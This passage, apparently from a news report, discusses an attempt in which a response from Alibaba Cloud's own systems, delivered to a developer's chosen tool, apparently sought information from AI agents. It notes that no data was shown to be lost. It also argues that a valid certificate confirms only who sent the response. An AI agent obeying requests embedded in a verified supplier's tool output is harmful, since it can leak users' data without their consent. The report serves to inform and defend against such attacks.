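The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The case is therefore a confirmed attempt in a live product, with no demonstrated loss of data. The company's stated aim was to detect abuse rather than to make money from any data it collected.

It also differs from the usual picture of an attacker sneaking text into somebody else's service. The developer had chosen the tool, and his checks indicated that the response came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems. A valid security certificate can confirm who sent a response, but an agent that trusted everything from a verified supplier would have had no reason to refuse.
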